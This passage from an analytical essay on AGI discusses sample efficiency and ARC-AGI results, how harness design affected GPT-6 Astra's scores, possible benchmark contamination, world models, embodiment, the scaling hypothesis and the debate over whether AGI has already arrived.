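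The comparison of 100 million words with 1.4 trillion tokens also leaves out evolution and sensory experience. A network starts with random weights, so its training has to do some of what evolution did for people. A child also gets years of sights, sounds and physical experience. But neither fully explains the gap. Chollet notes that evolution passes on information very slowly and can only record facts that stay true for a very long time. The human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, far less than the weights of a leading model. And children born blind still learn to speak, so visual data can't be essential to learning a language from so few words.

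A fairer comparison would give a person and a machine a task new to both, assume only the knowledge people are born with, and measure how much experience each needs. Chollet designed a test for this purpose, and results on its successive versions have become the main evidence on whether models lack sample efficiency.

### The three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each grid up to 30 squares wide and high, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to colour in every area enclosed by a line. Every task has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and the few examples leave little room for statistical learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that Chollet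 and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people take about 30 seconds on average to complete one of these tasks.

The Foundation introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 to test whether a system could combine several rules. The format is the same, but the solver might have to recolour large shapes using a key that links the number of holes in a small shape to a colour. People need about five minutes for each task.

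ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a square, but has to work out what the actions do and how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones. The games are meant to isolate abilities that static puzzles don't test, such as exploring, choosing a goal and changing plans. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the launch, also listed memory among the abilities the games would require.

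The score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. For each level, it is roughly

(human actions / system's actions)².

If the human figure is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The score measures how much experience of the game a system needs, regardless of how much computation it uses.

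The Foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by people, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The human figure for a level is the median among those who completed it. A typical person would therefore score well below 100%, and OpenAI has estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### The results from 2020 to September 2026

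For years ARC-AGI-1 seemed to confirm that language models couldn't learn new tasks from a few examples. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Systems built for the test did better. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best result on the private tasks rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* reports that Chollet then considered language models a dead end for AGI and thought the enthusiasm for them had set progress back by five to ten years.

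ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet wrote that people would have to revise their intuitions about AI. ARC Prize attributes the advance to reasoning at the time of use, and found that models without it still did poorly in 2026. Some of the apparent inability to learn from examples was therefore due to models not working on them for long enough. But OpenAI had also trained o3 on the test's public training tasks, so o3 had seen the format before, unlike a human taking the test for the first time.

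Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with 24%, using a small model further trained on the examples included in the test tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, scored 0.5% on it. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8% and Opus 5 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the harness ARC Prize uses for every company's models. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

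Astra also needed little experience. In one set of runs with OpenAI's features, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation had expected people to remain more efficient because it thought AI systems would have to explore more, even when they succeeded. It now finds that once leading models have worked out the rules, they usually play about as efficiently as people, though they are still expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

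### What the two harnesses reveal

With the Foundation's Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. In the table below, "effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
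|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model could see what it had done but not why, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many tokens.

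The weights were the same with both harnesses, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% can't reflect a difference in the network's ability to learn. Astra could evidently work out unfamiliar games from a few moves, but did much worse when the harness discarded part of its reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. So on these games, keeping earlier reasoning mattered more than thinking longer about the next move.

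This doesn't mean that the harness supplied the ability to learn. A harness from Duke University, whose developers had studied a few of the public games, raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. In that case, people had supplied much of the skill. The adapter's features, however, contain no strategy for these games, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts such settings if every customer can use them and they weren't developed for the test. Scores with the Foundation's own harness also rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, which better context management can't explain.

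The Foundation still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which also makes it easier to compare companies. The adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, because a person playing a game remembers her plan between moves without writing it down. On this reading, Astra's ability to learn a new game is mostly in the weights, but the system also needs the harness to store what it has learned. The widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two conditions and so exaggerates how much the model itself improved.

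Astra did all of its learning with fixed weights. Chollet's definition allows for this because it is based on how much information a system needs to become skilled. Under that definition, a system that starts without knowing a game's rules and ends up playing it well has acquired a skill, although some people would say that a system with fixed weights only applies what it already knew. Retaining the skill over a longer period, such as a month, is a separate problem that belongs to continual learning.

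### Whether the models had practised

A more serious objection to these results is that the models may have trained on similar puzzles. While testing Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation noticed that the model referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC tasks use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or any colours. The model had presumably seen a lot of ARC data in training.

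Keeping the test tasks secret doesn't prevent this kind of preparation. A developer can ask a model to invent tasks in the same style, have it solve them, check the solutions with a program and train it on the successes. After training on millions of tasks, the model would find few entirely new rules in the secret set. It would be closer to Sutskever's first student. In Chollet's terms, P would be high and G low, so a good score would be weaker evidence of its intelligence.

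ARC-AGI-3 makes such practice harder. Only 25 games are public, and the 110 private ones are more difficult and mostly use different mechanics. But anyone can invent similar games, and Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 did no better on Witness than two other leading models, and it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect these results if Opus 5 had practised on games of this type, though they don't establish what was in its training data, and a weak result on one game could have other causes.

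The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out later. Its result would still have some value even if it had practiced on similar games. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games, and a system that has played thousands of games and learns the next one in half as many moves as a person has learned something general about games. It is harder to tell how far that ability extends beyond games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. A good check would be to give Astra and some beginners an unfamiliar task of a completely different kind, such as learning a small company's filing system or being taught an invented board game, and count the corrections each one needs.

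### How much faster learning would add

During training, current systems still need vastly more data than people do, but once trained, at least one can learn small games in fewer actions than people need. The vast training may be what makes this quick learning possible. Evolution and childhood do something similar for people, though, and once a company has paid to train a model, every copy benefits.

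Under the Foundation's definition, AGI can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, so it must learn efficiently. Hassabis's definition, which requires all human cognitive capabilities, seems to require this too. OpenAI's definition is less demanding, since a company could buy enough data for many common jobs, and customers wouldn't care how many examples the system had needed. But that approach works best where there is plenty of material and an easy way to check answers, and the Foundation argues that current reasoning models are reliable only in such fields. Much paid work involves a particular client, machine or office, for which the necessary thousands of examples don't exist.

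Adding efficient learning might come close to completing AGI if it worked for every kind of skill. Sutskever imagines a system like an extremely able 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He points out that a person isn't an AGI either, if AGI means already being able to do everything. But the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a person is so broad that it is almost the same thing as AGI. Engineers can test the narrower ability to learn an unfamiliar game in a few moves, and Astra has it. ARC Prize considers this meaningful progress and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

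The two harnesses are also evidence that something else is missing, because a fast learner did much worse when it couldn't keep its reasoning throughout a single game. Over a career, it would have to keep far more. ARC-AGI-3 is also much simpler than most of what people have to learn. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Astra could describe such a game completely in a few lines of symbols, which nobody can do for a kitchen or a hospital ward.

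## World models and bodies

Someone making coffee in a strange kitchen can guess which cupboard holds the cups and knows, before touching the kettle, that tilting it too far will spill the water. These expectations come from a world model, an internal model of how an environment works that can predict the effects of actions. It works like a function

s′ = f(s, a),

where s is the current state of the environment, a is an action and s′ is the state that results. For a kitchen, a system has to learn f, because nobody can write it out.

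People who consider world models the missing ingredient often make two claims: that generative models lack a good one, and that a system can't get one without perceiving and acting through a body. Either could be true without the other. A system might learn how cups fall by watching videos, and a cheap robot vacuum cleaner has a body but just turns round when it hits a wall. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) argues that AGI needs a body, and points out that Yann LeCun, the best-known advocate of world models, hardly mentions bodies.

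### LeCun's case against predicting everything

LeCun developed the convolutional networks behind many image-recognition systems and spent 12 years at Meta before leaving to found the company AMI. AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

LeCun also argues that text contains too little of the world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In earlier talks, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, which gives a total of 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. By comparison, thirty trillion tokens of text, at three bytes each, contain 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

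Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, though. Most of what a child sees is almost the same as what she saw a moment earlier, and she could watch kettles for years without learning the boiling point of water, which a book can state in one sentence. The argument is stronger if it is about the kind of information rather than the amount. Writers leave out what every reader already knows, such as how a full cup behaves when someone carries it upstairs. But even Flamingo was trained on images and video, so this objection applies only to generative models trained on text alone.

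LeCun's other argument does apply to models that generate images and video. Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026) reproduces the company's statement that much sensor data is unpredictable, and that generative methods therefore handle it badly. If a ball is equally likely to land one metre to the left or right, a network that predicts "left" has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, averaging 2. If it predicts the middle, its error is always 1. Training to reduce squared error therefore favours the middle, where the ball never lands. In a picture, the equivalent is a blur. Modern video generators avoid the blur by picking one possible outcome and drawing it sharply, but they still have to draw every leaf on a tree to show a car driving past.

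### Predicting abstract features

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A version for controlling a robot learns as follows:

1. An encoder network turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, or features.
2. A predictor network takes these features and an action, and predicts the features of the next image.
3. The encoder turns the actual next image into features.
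4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the predicted features and the actual ones.

Because the network never has to redraw the image, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of leaves. But it could also leave out everything by producing the same features for every image, in which case the predictor would always be right and the system would have learned nothing. LeJEPA, a version from November 2025, prevents this by also training the encoder to spread its features evenly in all directions, in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

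To act, the robot encodes a picture of its goal, runs many possible sequences of actions through the predictor, and picks the sequence whose predicted features end up closest to those of the picture. It carries out the first action or two, then looks again and makes a new plan.

In May 2026 David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved under what conditions LeJEPA's features match the real variables behind an image, such as an object's position and speed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) explains that the real variables must follow a Gaussian distribution and the training data must cover the possible states roughly evenly. The researchers tested this on images of a simulated arm with two joints. They used R² to measure how well the features predicted the joint angles, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average. R² was about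 0.95 when the arm's positions covered the whole range evenly, but never above 0.5 when the data came from a program pursuing a goal. This result is discouraging for household robots, because people and robots in a kitchen spend nearly all their time pursuing goals. Tech Times adds that a second paper from LeCun's group found current world models brittle.

JEPAs are improving quickly. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes one that learns its features, predictions and choice of actions together. Compared with earlier JEPAs that plan from images, it raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. It also planned 32 times faster. It was only competitive with established methods at imitating demonstrations, both in simulation and on physical robots. These results don't show that JEPAs learn more about the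 world than generative models do.

LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes that AMI had no product or research result when it raised its money. The closest thing was VL-JEPA, which LeCun and some of AMI's future engineers published in December 2025. It reportedly matched slightly larger models at understanding images while doing about a third of the decoding work, which is a gain in efficiency more than in understanding. In a September 2026 lecture, LeCun still called predicting pixels a false problem, according to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

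### What a network learns from predicting moves and orbits

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a world model can arise from prediction alone. They trained a network on records of the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a grid and turn over their opponent's. The records listed only the squares played, not the state of the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a probe, a small second network, which could identify what was on each square from the first network's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to represent a different board, the first network predicted moves that were legal on that board, which showed that it was using a representation of the board to make its predictions.

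In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a network also uses the board when it learns something new. Their Othello transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 labelled examples, and checked how it labelled other games. Different orders of moves can produce the same board, and a network that relied on the board would give the same label in each case. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

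The trained network tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. It had apparently learned little more about the board than it needed to predict legal moves. In another test, this incomplete knowledge still carried over to a new task. When the researchers trained both transformers to judge which player had more discs, the one with Othello training reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the other.

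Vafa and colleagues' experiment with planets is better known. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits because he had found that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained a transformer on the orbits of 10 million simulated solar systems, until its predictions of planets' positions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. For one sample of solar systems, the program found that the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't even depend on distance. Five samples gave five different formulas, all wrong. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

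*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this failure to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token. The tokens initially gave the network no information about which positions were close together, and it never fully learned this. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the network would learn to handle its own errors. They also varied how many earlier positions it received as input.

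| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The reason is that, over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network given only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which depends on gravity. A network given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue it. Fitting an ellipse also gave more accurate predictions because noise affected it less. Training on prediction alone therefore favoured Kepler's description, and the researchers got Newton's by building in the physical fact that only the last two positions matter. They also relied on probes, which Vafa and colleagues warn can find quantities in a network that the network doesn't use, so it remains unclear whether Liu's network would apply the force law to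 a new problem.

### World models in large language models

Networks trained only on orbits or board games take little compute to study, but their training data contains no physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a small test on three leading language models of 2025. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor. However, the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so a model could have learned Newton's law but failed to recognise that it applied.

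A language model can also serve directly as a world model, by describing what an action would lead to. A system called WebDreamer uses one to describe what would happen if it clicked on each of several links, and then chooses a link. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that this worked substantially better than just reacting to each page, but that predictions further into the future were much less accurate. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) adds that ordinary language training doesn't guarantee good predictions about unfamiliar actions.

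In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue that the training objective is at fault, because next-word prediction doesn't force a model to keep a consistent record of the situation the words describe. They invented a game called FLUX, wrote its rules in English and turned the rules into a simulator. Agents trained in the simulator by reinforcement learning won about 79% of their games, while language models playing from text descriptions won 11%. The language models made invalid moves and lost track of the game. But the reinforcement-learning agents had an exact record of the game's state and could practise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a world model. A language model that programs well might also write the simulator itself from the rules and use it to plan.

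Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence that a generative model can acquire a world model. Astra couldn't have played so efficiently without working out what each action did, and it needed no separate network to do this. It is still doubtful whether these world models are accurate enough for messier environments and long plans.

### Whether understanding requires a body

*Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a supercomputer feeds a disembodied brain the signals of a normal life. Putnam argued that the brain's word "vat" wouldn't refer to real vats, because nothing connects the word to them. Ma and colleagues think language models are in the same position, since they learn only how words relate to other words. They describe a conversation in which two copies of GPT-4 started with the weather and were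 soon only thanking each other. In their view, an agent has to form its concepts by handling real objects, through repeated trial and error.

But what a word refers to is a separate question from what a system can do. If the simulated life were accurate, Putnam's brain could plan a dinner, and could probably cook one if given a body. GPT-4's endless thanks may come more from its training as a polite assistant than from a lack of contact with the world. Ma and colleagues also cite GPT-4's poor results in mathematics as a sign that it memorised without reasoning, but the proofs of 2026 make that claim hard to defend for current models.

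Tan and Jaiswal have more practical reasons. They argue that a system can't plan a route through a building without considering headroom and how much weight the floor can bear, and that any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on somebody having eaten a similar one. The second point is true, but that somebody doesn't have to be the speaker. Most people know that some mushrooms are deadly without having tried them. Tan and Jaiswal also count virtual bodies as bodies, so even if they are right, AGI might need only a good simulation.

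The argument that a system needs to act is stronger than the argument that it needs a body. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause rain. A system that only watches may mistake correlation for causation, and Alaswad and colleagues accept that this applies to world models trained on passive data as well as to language models. Experiments are the surest way to tell the difference. But software agents already run experiments, for example by changing one line of a program to see whether an error disappears, and they can read about millions of experiments by people.

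Disabled people provide some evidence of how much perception and movement general intelligence needs. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through touch, and graduated from university. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan had such severe cerebral palsy from birth that he couldn't speak or use his hands. He typed with a stick attached to his forehead, and won a major British literary prize in 1987. So general intelligence doesn't require sight and hearing, or skilled use of the hands. But Keller could explore by touch, and Nolan could see, hear and get other people to do things, so neither case shows what would happen to a mind with no senses and no influence on its surroundings. Their brains had also evolved to control bodies, which might have made up for some of the experience they lacked.

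### Robots controlled by large models

Developers connect large models to robots in two main ways. A language model can choose from skills that engineers have already programmed, such as "open drawer", or a network can take in camera images and an instruction and produce the motor commands itself. The first approach limits the robot to the programmed skills. Producing motor commands is more flexible, but learning to do it takes a lot of data. No source of that data is comparable to the web, so someone usually has to guide a robot through each demonstration.

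*Towards General Embodied Intelligence* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work and finds that robots can navigate and handle objects, but often depend on rigid control software built for one task. They also have trouble with long tasks and complex decisions. Earlier reviews compared in the survey report that skills learned in simulation transfer poorly to real machines. The survey may understate what robots can do now, but LeWAM's results from October 2026 are consistent with it. Making coffee takes more than five contacts with objects, and even if a robot succeeded at each contact 89.7% of the time, it would get through five in a row only about 58% of the time.

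A system that could do every desk job but couldn't make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen might not count as AGI under OpenAI's definition, because much paid work is physical. It could still pass the test from Hendrycks and colleagues, which excludes physical skills. Tan and Jaiswal object that anyone who dismisses movement as mere robotics could dismiss vision and language in the same way, until only abstract reasoning is left.

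One test of what the system lacks would be to let it see the kitchen through a camera and tell a person what to do. If it could find the coffee, notice that the machine had no water and warn the person about the hot plate, it would have a good model of the kitchen and lack only motor control. A paralysed person who directs a carer is in a similar position, and nobody would doubt that person's general intelligence. If the system's instructions made no sense, the problem would be its understanding, which better hands wouldn't fix.

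### Whether either would complete AGI

Current generative models have world models of some things, so they only partly lack this ingredient. AGI almost certainly needs a good world model, because planning depends on predicting what actions will do. That world model might not have to be a separate component or be trained by LeCun's method. Adding a better world model wouldn't be enough for AGI by the stricter definitions, since a system could predict the results of its actions well and still forget them by the next day. LeCun's 2022 design for an intelligent machine included five other modules besides the world model, among them a short-term memory and a module that estimates how good or bad a situation is. A model that could predict everything a person can, in any environment, would come much closer to AGI, but building it would require solving most of the other problems too.

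Chatbots lack a body, but AGI needs one only if the definition includes physical work or if some knowledge can't be gained without one, and the evidence for such knowledge is weak. A body is also clearly not enough for AGI. In 2022, Gato could stack blocks with a robot arm, but the arm didn't improve its reasoning or memory.

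## The views that nothing is missing, or many things are

People who look for a missing ingredient assume that current systems need something that scaling them up won't provide. Some researchers disagree and expect larger models and ordinary engineering to be enough for AGI. Others think AGI has already arrived. Still others agree that current systems lack something, but think they lack many things or that generative models are the wrong foundation.

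### The scaling hypothesis

According to the scaling hypothesis, intelligence comes from simple learning methods given enough computing power and varied data. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, made many people take the idea seriously. It was 117 times as large as GPT-2 and had a similar design, yet it could learn a new task from a few examples in its context window, an ability nobody had built into it.

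In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern distinguished a strong and a weak version of the claim. In the strong version, once researchers have found a design that scales, they only need to train larger networks, because sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, researchers still have to discover the right algorithm for each part of the mind, and scale helps only after they do. The weak version is therefore compatible with several missing ingredients.

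The argument for the strong version has roughly five steps:

1. What people write depends on logic, causes, physical facts and other people's motives.
2. A network can't predict writing perfectly unless it gets all of these right.
3. Training removes the common, easy errors first, so the errors that remain are increasingly the ones that take understanding to fix.
4. Larger networks with more data keep making fewer errors, at a predictable rate.
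5. A large enough network will therefore predict text as well as a person does, and by then it will understand what a person understands.

Gwern illustrates the third step with bits per character, a measure of how uncertain a network is about the next character. An untrained network needs 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits. People need about 0.7. Late in training, serious mistakes hardly affect the average. A network that guessed at random whether to call Janelle "he" or "she" would do worse by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the error.

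OpenAI's measurements supported the fourth step. Across models of different sizes, the average penalty per token was close to

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048,

where C is the amount of computation in training, in petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.) GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, which gives a penalty of 1.73. Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the penalty by about 10%, so a thousandfold increase would bring it to 1.24. But the formula doesn't predict what a model with that penalty could do, and Gwern admitted that neither he nor anyone he knew of could say.

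He had never found the argument convincing by itself. Many algorithms can in theory solve any problem if they run on a computer bigger than the universe, and text prediction might have been another. It might have needed more text than exists, or networks might have kept memorising facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because it worked. In an earlier interview, Patel asked Dario Amodei why scaling works, and Amodei likewise began by admitting that nobody really knew.

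Supporters of scaling also cite a historical argument from Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton observed that AI researchers tend to build their own knowledge into their systems. This helps at first, but later stops helping and gets in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning methods that can use more computation as it gets cheaper. In chess, massive search beat programs that relied on human understanding, and something similar happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with hand-built knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

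This history gives reason to doubt some proposed ingredients. Chollet would build in assumptions about objects, agents and space, and Sutton names all three as things the system should discover for itself. But even if general methods work best, text prediction may not be the right one, and Sutton doesn't think it is. He also notes that modern vision networks still have a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, so developers can't always leave everything to learning.

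Amodei wrote an early statement of the hypothesis, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in 2017. In February 2026 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he still believed it, and that it had never been specifically about language models. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he still thinks the same seven factors matter: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and variety, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scales, and two techniques for keeping the network's calculations stable. The list doesn't include a new design for memory or planning.

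### Whether scale supplied reasoning and agency

The results on ARC-AGI-1 are a fairly good test of whether larger text predictors would have learned to reason without a new kind of training. Developers used far more computation to train GPT-4o than GPT-3, yet scores hardly rose. They rose sharply only with o3, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason. Similarly, GPT-4 seldom finished anything substantial inside AutoGPT, and agents became dependable only after developers trained them with rewards for whole sequences of actions. In both cases, making the predictors larger was not enough, at least at the sizes companies could afford.

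The new training wouldn't have worked without scale, though, because much weaker models would almost never have produced a success to learn from. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that models had taken only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Models grew, training changed and harnesses improved during those years, so we can't tell from this progress which change mattered most.

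Predictions from before these changes are hard to score. In *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist expected bigger models to be useful but no smarter than GPT-3 in any important way. They would get better at producing text that looked like abstract reasoning, but little would come of it. The proofs that models produced in 2026 seem to refute this, but nostalgebraist was writing about larger models of the same kind as GPT-3, and the models behind the proofs were trained differently.

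Gwern could make a similar defence, because he didn't assume in his 2020 essay that text prediction would do everything. He imagined a far larger transformer, trained on text, video and robot data, as the core of an agent that planned and learned by reinforcement on thousands of tasks such as coding. In 2025 he added a note that this had roughly happened.

Both sides can therefore cite o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as evidence. Those who believe in missing ingredients can point out that people said in 2022 that a reasoning loop was missing, and that scores rose sharply after OpenAI trained a model to use one. Khoja and Hiscott use the first reasoning models as their standard example of a breakthrough. Supporters of scaling can answer that the network was still a transformer, the rewards were simple, and reinforcement learning was decades old. Amodei lists reinforcement learning as just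 another objective that scales. *Scaling Hypothesis Holds Across Pre-Training and RL*, a summary of the February interview, reports his observation that scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of the amount of reinforcement learning, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points.

The two sides agree on what OpenAI did and disagree about what counts as new. An ingredient can be missing from every existing system even though researchers already know all its parts. This was true of the reasoning loop in 2022, when reinforcement learning and chains of thought both existed but nobody had combined them successfully on a large scale. If the same turns out to be true of continual learning, a company could build it with engineering and a large budget, and both sides would again say they had been right.

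The scaling hypothesis risks becoming too broad to be wrong. If any training objective that benefits from more computation counts as scaling, almost every future success in machine learning will confirm the hypothesis. Patel raised this problem with Amodei, noting that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law and asking what the hypothesis now was. The claim would be easier to test if its supporters said in advance which changes they would count as new ideas. Critics have changed their position too. In 2022, Gwern complained in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that results people had once called impossible were now dismissed as "just engineering", too obvious to deserve credit.

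### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models were general in five respects: they covered almost any topic, did many kinds of task, handled several kinds of data, worked in dozens of languages, and could follow instructions for tasks that were new to them. The last matters most to the argument because a model that learns from its context window can attempt anything a user can describe, while a chess program can only do what its engineers planned.

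They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run loops and conditional instructions. On this view, later machines only did the same thing better. But ENIAC's history also supports the other side. Its operators originally programmed it by setting switches and plugging in cables, which could take days, and its fast memory held only 20 numbers. Storing the program in memory was a major later advance. A system can therefore be general and still lack something very important, so the comparison leaves open whether generative models are missing an ingredient such as lasting memory.

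Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that language may be an AGI-complete task. In his view, a model that masters language can take on an open-ended set of requests, because people can put almost any request into words. But Musser notes that people can lose language to brain damage and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't so cleanly separated in models.

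That reply may be correct, but a model that can attempt any task can't necessarily do it. On the list of ten abilities, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing but none for long-term memory storage. Mastering language therefore isn't AGI-complete if it means only what that test measures. It would be AGI-complete if it meant following any instruction as well as a person could, including an instruction to remember something for a year, but current models haven't mastered language in that sense.

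The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis answered the 2023 essay within days. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) wrote that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had moved the goalposts. He had earlier consulted Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who introduced the term AGI, about what it should require, and current models met few of those criteria. They couldn't reliably follow the rules of chess, and Marcus's nine-year-old was better at multiplying five-digit numbers. Marcus and Davis also denied that usefulness for many purposes amounts to general intelligence. They pointed to the World Wide Web, which isn't an AGI even though it began as a way to share scientific papers and now supports shopping and much else.

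The multiplication example is out of date, because a model can now work through the multiplication in writing or run a short program. The objection about the web is also weak, since the web doesn't work out how to do a new task from a description. Marcus and Davis had a better argument against the claim that models already had the most important parts of AGI. Nobody can know which parts are most important until somebody has built AGI. The same uncertainty applies to their own estimate that AGI was probably still a few paradigm shifts away.

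Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their claim to tasks that people can describe in words and that have "quantifiable performance". That limit now looks significant, because the agents of 2026 do best where a program can score the result, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations the agents designed were useful. Someone who regards judgement about unscored work as central to intelligence will think the claim leaves out most of what matters.

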